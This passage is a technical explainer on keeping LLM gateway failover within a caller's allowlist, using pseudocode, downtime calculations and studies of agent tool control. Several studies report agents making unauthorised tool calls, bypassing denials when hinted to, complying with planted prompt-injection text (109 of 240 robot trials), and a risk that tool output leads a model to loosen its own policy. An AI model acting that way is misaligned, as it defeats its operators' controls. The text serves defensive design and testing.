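Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of mistake in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* They gave language models descriptions of programming problems and C programs, 903 of which were wrong, and asked for specifications without saying which programs had errors. Some wrong programs passed the resulting checks because the specification was too weak to expose the error or had copied it. More elaborate prompting at best reduced the problem.

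Writing a specification from a description alone is also unreliable. In *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026), the strongest model tested wrote a correct TLA+ specification only 16% of the time, or 26% when it was also given the names to use. The models worked without Specula's repeated checks, so the result probably understates what an agent can do with feedback.

It makes sense for an agent to describe the gateway's behaviour from its code and for someone who knows the policy to write the invariant. The invariant for the allowlist is only a line or two long.

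### Running policy tests with every build

A gateway or agent that passes its tests today may fail them after an update, so developers need to repeat them. *AgentTrustCI* (Gupta, 2026) describes a framework that examines recordings of an agent's work whenever developers build a new version. It checks whether the agent used permitted tools and parameters, whether details in its answer appear in the tools' results, and whether it followed the required steps.

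In one case, the agent gives a correct product description but runs a search that the workflow doesn't allow. A test that checked only the answer would miss the fault. The framework correctly classified all 55 of Gupta's synthetic cases, including 30 with a fault. Each of the three checks caught ten faults on its own, but Gupta had designed each fault for one check to catch, so these results don't show how the framework would perform on real mistakes.

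The framework could catch an agent that uses `exec` after a failover if the test's allowlist omits that tool. It would miss an extra tool that the agent received but didn't use, because the recording contains only the calls the agent made. The recording also lacks the name of the model that answered, so developers would have to add it to test a model allowlist. As with LiteLLM's model lists, an empty tool allowlist means no restriction.

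Gupta's tests replay stored recordings instead of running a live agent, so they show only that the checker works. To test a new version of the agent, developers have to make new recordings with it, including some with forced failures.

They also need to keep the expected results separate from what the new version does. Gupta advises having someone review each change to the expected results. If the build updated them automatically, a release that let C answer c's requests would make C the expected answer, and every later test would pass.

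## Which designs keep failover within the allowlist, and what do they cost?

Five designs can keep failover within the allowlist. The table applies them to the four-model example, where caller c may use A and B, and a request for A can fall back to B, C or D.

| Design | How it works | Widening it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter the chain before routing | The gateway removes C and D when the request arrives | Fallback to a model that c may not use | Permissions that change during the request, and failover code with its own list |
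| Check at every dispatch | The gateway compares each candidate with the current policy just before sending | The same, plus fallback to a model that c has just lost | Any code that sends requests without the check |
| Carry the caller's limits | The request keeps its original limits on tools, region and account, and a candidate's own rules can only narrow them | Extra tools or looser data rules after a switch | Original limits that were too broad, and agents that lose a tool they need |
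| Allow no failover | The gateway returns A's error | All widening through failover | Faults in the access check, and every outage at A |
| Keep an emergency set | The operator approves a few extra models or actions for named failures | Fallback to anything else | Callers who can cause or fake the failure |

For a gateway that many teams share, the best combination is to carry the caller's limits with each request and check them at every dispatch. Filtering then adds little protection, though it avoids evaluating candidates that the check would reject.

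### Checking candidates and carrying limits

*Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) tested a proxy for MCP tools that hides forbidden tools from an agent's list of available tools, then checks permission again at each call. Without filtering, the rate of unauthorised calls ranged from 48.5% to 68.5% across three models. Giving the models an explicit list of permitted tools still left up to 37% of adversarial attempts unblocked. With the proxy, the rate of unauthorised calls was zero. The proxy works outside the model, so its protection should still hold after failover to a more easily misled model. It doesn't cover an agent that passes work to another agent with broader permissions.

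According to Bifrost's *retries and fallbacks*, the gateway runs its routing rules only once but checks each fallback's provider and model against the caller's key. If the caller supplied a provider key for the first attempt, Bifrost drops it and uses a key for the fallback provider, since an OpenAI key won't work at Anthropic. A customer who supplied a key to keep traffic on their own account could therefore find that traffic on the gateway operator's account instead. To prevent this, a gateway also needs to carry limits to each fallback, such as a rule that only the customer's accounts may serve the request.

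Two layers of policy can work the same way. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), whoever is responsible for a data source sets the maximum access, and a separate policy for each agent can only narrow it. AnyInt's *Gateway Strategy & Fallback (Gateway ↔ Executor)* describes a gateway that tries at most one backup, which must be on both the provider's list and the user's.

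Taking an intersection keeps the entries that the two lists share, which is better than rejecting the whole request because one entry is forbidden. Amazon Bedrock can spread requests for one model over several regions, but according to AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles*, a request fails if an organisation's policy blocks any of those regions, even if it allows others. In an example from AWS's *geographic cross region inference*, a Claude model can run in three US regions. A company that permits only one has to permit all three before this routing works properly, so the strict rule protects the data but also gives administrators a reason to loosen the policy.

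### The check at dispatch

This pseudocode checks a candidate just before dispatch and carries the caller's limits from one attempt to the next:

```
dispatch(request, candidate):
    policy = current_policy(request.original_caller)
    if policy is unavailable:
        stop and return an error

    for value in (candidate.model,
                  candidate.region,
                  candidate.credential):
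        if value is unknown:
            reject candidate

    rule = one rule in policy that allows this model
           in this region with this credential
    if no such rule exists:
        reject candidate

    tools = request.tools ∩ rule.tools
    if tools lacks anything in request.required_tools:
        reject candidate

    request.tools = tools
    write_log(request, candidate, policy.version)
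    send(request, candidate)
```

"Reject candidate" ends the function, and the gateway tries the next fallback. If none is left, it returns the first model's error to the caller. If the policy is unavailable, the gateway stops at once, because every other candidate would fail the check too.

One rule has to cover the model, region and credential together. Suppose a caller may use model A in the United States and model B in the European Union. If the gateway checked the fields separately, it would find B on the list of models and the United States on the list of regions, and wrongly send a request to B in the United States.

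As with the earlier intersection rule, the tool list can only shrink. Any tool the rule doesn't mention is removed, so unknown tools need no separate test. The list must include provider-run tools, such as web search.

The function looks up the original caller, so later code can't substitute a more powerful identity. It still depends on correct authentication. It also protects only the requests that pass through it, so circuit breakers and parallel retries have to call it too.

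Denying unknown values sometimes blocks harmless requests. For example, a deployment without a region label is unusable until someone adds the label, even for callers who are allowed to use any region.

### What a shorter chain costs

An enforced allowlist leaves some callers with fewer models to fall back on. Suppose three providers are each up 99% of the time and fail independently. A request fails only when all n allowed candidates are down at once, so the expected downtime in a 30-day month of 720 hours is

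720 × 0.01ⁿ hours.

| Allowed candidates | Downtime per month, independent failures | Downtime per month, a tenth of it shared |
|---|---|---|
| One | 7.2 hours | 7.2 hours |
| Two | 4.3 minutes | 47 minutes |
| Three | 2.6 seconds | 43 minutes |

If models fail independently, a second candidate prevents more than seven hours of downtime a month, and a third prevents about four more minutes. Caller c therefore loses very little by keeping A and B and giving up C and D, provided A and B run on different providers. The added downtime falls mainly on callers who may use only one model.

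An operator can often give those callers a second candidate without adding a model, because several providers serve the same model. Tetrate's *What Happens to Your AI Agents When Anthropic or OpenAI Goes Down?* recommends trying the same model at another provider first, for example Claude through Amazon or Google, because the agent should behave much as before. Tetrate sells a gateway, but the advice is sensible. The second provider still needs permission to receive the data.

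The allowlist check can also go down. If the service that supplies the policy is up 99.9% of the time and the gateway rejects requests when it can't reach that service, callers lose about 43 minutes a month, no matter how many models they are allowed to use. A gateway can avoid most of this downtime by caching the policy for a few minutes, but a revoked permission may then keep working for that long.

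### When providers fail together

The table's last column assumes that all three providers are down together 0.1% of the time because of some shared cause. Each provider is still down 1% of the time in total. If q is the shared part and p is the chance that a provider is down for its own reasons, the chance that all n are down is

q + (1 − q)pⁿ,

with q = 0.001 and p ≈ 0.009. Extra candidates shrink only the second term. Even a hundred providers would leave about 43 minutes of downtime.

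Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had problems at the same time on September 3, 2026. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* puts the start of Anthropic's errors at about 13:23 UTC and Grok's at 13:30. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), a routing error at OpenAI lasted from about 14:43 to 15:17. Anthropic's errors continued until 16:16, and some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours.

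All three companies therefore had problems at the same time for at least 34 minutes. If their failures were independent, they would overlap for only 2.6 seconds a month and take about 65 years to add up to that. The comparison is rough, because many requests still got through. OpenAI's reports also listed ChatGPT and Codex, not the API that a gateway would normally use, so some gateways could probably still fall back to OpenAI.

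Nobody has established a common cause. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners", but Xinhua found no public confirmation of a link to the other two. CircleID points out that separate failures at the same time can cause much the same trouble as a shared one. An operator who wants real redundancy should ask where each provider runs its models, though providers may not say.

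### When the allowlist rejects too much

A check that fails closed can also block callers who have permission. On February 23, 2026, LiteLLM gateways rejected requests for a new Claude model from callers whose keys listed `anthropic/*`, a wildcard that permits every Anthropic model (Kankute, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026, *Incident Report*).

To apply the wildcard, LiteLLM has to identify a model's provider. It built a set of Anthropic's model names from its price list, but only at startup. When an administrator reloaded the price list to add `claude-sonnet-4-6`, the code didn't rebuild the set, and reloading again didn't help. LiteLLM couldn't identify the new model's provider, so the wildcard didn't match and the gateway returned a 401 error.

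It took about three hours to find the cause and deploy a fix. Older Claude models kept working, but wildcards for other providers had the same bug. LiteLLM now rebuilds the sets after every reload. A new test checks that the Anthropic wildcard both grants and denies access correctly.

Three hours is about 40 times the monthly downtime calculated for two candidates that fail independently. A bug in the check can therefore cause more downtime than the outages that failover covers, although this one affected only new models.

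Failing open would still have been worse. If LiteLLM had accepted any model whose provider it couldn't identify, a key restricted to Anthropic's models could also have reached other companies' new models, and nobody would have had a reason to complain. Instead, callers got an error that named the model they wanted and the pattern their key allowed, which gave the developers something to investigate.

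DataRobot's *LLM gateway permissions and evaluation* describes a gateway that, like PayPal's, hides the existence of restricted models from users who are denied access, which makes an overly strict rule harder to recognise. In one of its examples, a company allows everyone to use Azure's models and then denies GPT-4o to its engineers. Because a rule for one model replaces the provider's rules, the executives lose GPT-4o as well. To restore their access, the administrator has to add a company-wide allow rule for GPT-4o itself.

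Permissions should fail closed by default, but administrators need to see why a request failed. They also need a quick way to add an exact model name when a wildcard breaks.

### What happens after a denial

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a system that controls agents' tool calls, the policy also covers what happens after a call is blocked. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments and specifies whether Progent responds to a blocked call by stopping the agent, asking the user or returning a message to the agent. Progent blocks any call that matches no rule.

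By default, the message tells the agent to "try other tools or arguments" and carry on with the task. Hints of this kind made agents bypass far more denials in Lian and colleagues' experiments. The hint is less dangerous here because the substitute call must pass the same policy, but that policy may still allow another tool with the same effect.

A language model writes Progent's policy for each task and revises it as the agent learns more. A solver then compares the old and new policies. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a revision P′ takes effect automatically when

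A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

A revision that goes beyond the current limits needs approval. In tests, only 6% of revisions needed it. A gateway could treat failover the same way, switching automatically when the replacement stays within the current limits and asking someone for approval when it doesn't. At three in the morning, though, no one may be available to respond, so the request may amount to a denial.

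In tests with GPT-4o, now an old model, Progent cut the success rate of prompt injection attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday agent tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, another benchmark. Every expansion was approved automatically in these tests. When a person reviewed the policies instead, no attacks succeeded.

Progent also lets an organisation set a fixed policy for all tasks. A task's own policy can't allow a call that the fixed policy forbids, but under the published algorithm it can allow one that the fixed policy doesn't mention. An organisation that wants to limit all tasks to a certain set of calls therefore has to forbid every other call in the fixed policy.

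Later work has found limits and suggested additions. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warned that malicious text in a tool's result could lead the language model to loosen the policy. The solver prevents this from happening silently, unless the operator approves every expansion automatically. *NOMOS* (2026) credits Progent's third version with that check, but notes that Progent doesn't test whether each rule can operate. *TraceGrant* (2026) adds a record of the task's progress and remaining action budget, which could stop an agent from repeating a payment after a failover.

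### No failover, or a small emergency set

Some operators may prefer not to fail over at all. AWS's article *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* describes fallback as one of the hardest things to get right in such systems. In its example, an airport's display boards fail and staff can write flight times on whiteboards, but these are hard to read and keep up to date, and people make mistakes copying the information. AnyInt does not fail over by default, so a request uses one chosen provider key and fails if that key fails.

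With one provider up 99% of the time, this means the full 7.2 hours of downtime a month. A nightly job can usually wait, but an agent that stops halfway through a repair may do harm.

One compromise is to authorise a small set of emergency actions in advance. Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) describe such a set for robots in *AuthGuard-R*. An operator signs a mission that lists the permitted actions, objects and places. A language model proposes each action, and a separate gate checks it against the mission. The gate rejects the action if the mission has expired, a field is missing or the checking code raises an error. A separate policy can authorise a few safety actions in advance, such as stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position or asking a person for help. If the gate crashes, the robot must never carry out the model's unchecked proposal.

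The tests covered attacks on the mission, not crashes. Each of 240 trials included planted text meant to change the robot's task, such as a new destination. The two language models tested complied in 109 trials, and the gate rejected the resulting action every time. In a separate set of 11 hand-written attacks, a safety check alone accepted all 11 because none was physically dangerous. With the authorisation gate added, the system rejected all 11 and still accepted all seven legitimate actions.

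An early run exposed a mistake that matters for any emergency set. The mission left out the condition that the robot should return to base only when its battery was low, so the gate allowed the return when it shouldn't have. After the researchers added the condition, the gate rejected the same action.

A gateway's emergency set might be one model on the company's own servers, with tools only for saving work and alerting a person. The operator should approve it for particular callers and limit it to outages the gateway has confirmed, so that callers can't trigger it themselves.

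### What to log, and what notices miss

An auditor needs at least four facts about each switch:

| Field | Example | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Selected model | A | What the caller asked for |
| Serving model | B | Which model answered |
| Reason | A timed out | Whether the failure justified a switch |
| Policy version | 42 | Whether the caller could use B at that moment |

Operators are most likely to leave the policy version out of the log. If an administrator revokes B an hour after a fallback, an auditor who checks only the current policy will mistake a legitimate switch for a violation. If the administrator instead adds B after the fallback, the auditor will mistake a violation for a legitimate switch. AnyInt logs the version of the settings that tie a caller to a provider, along with the account that served the request. OpenClaw logs both models, the reason for the switch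 and the outcome, but its documentation doesn't mention a policy version.

The gateway should record every dispatch, not just the one that produced the answer. Otherwise the log will omit a model that received the prompt and then timed out. Bifrost records each retry and fallback but keeps only the error's type and status code, because a provider's full message can repeat an API key or the user's text. The error types therefore need to distinguish refusals from technical faults.

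Someone could also alter the log. In AuthGuard-R, each record includes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the previous record, so changing an old record changes every later hash. An attacker could still replace the whole log, so the system also signs the latest hash or stores it elsewhere. These measures protect only the records that the gate wrote.

Notices to users are a weaker safeguard. OpenClaw leaves them out of group chats. In private conversations it announces both the switch to a fallback and the return to the selected model, but it doesn't repeat the notice for later messages on the same fallback. Its text-to-speech feature skips notices, so listeners don't hear about the switch. The `/status` command shows both models and the reason for the switch, but only when a user runs it.

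When an agent works unattended, nobody is there to read a notice. Bifrost's response identifies the provider that answered and whether it was a fallback, so a client program could check this and discard an answer from the wrong provider. By then, though, that provider has already received the prompt.
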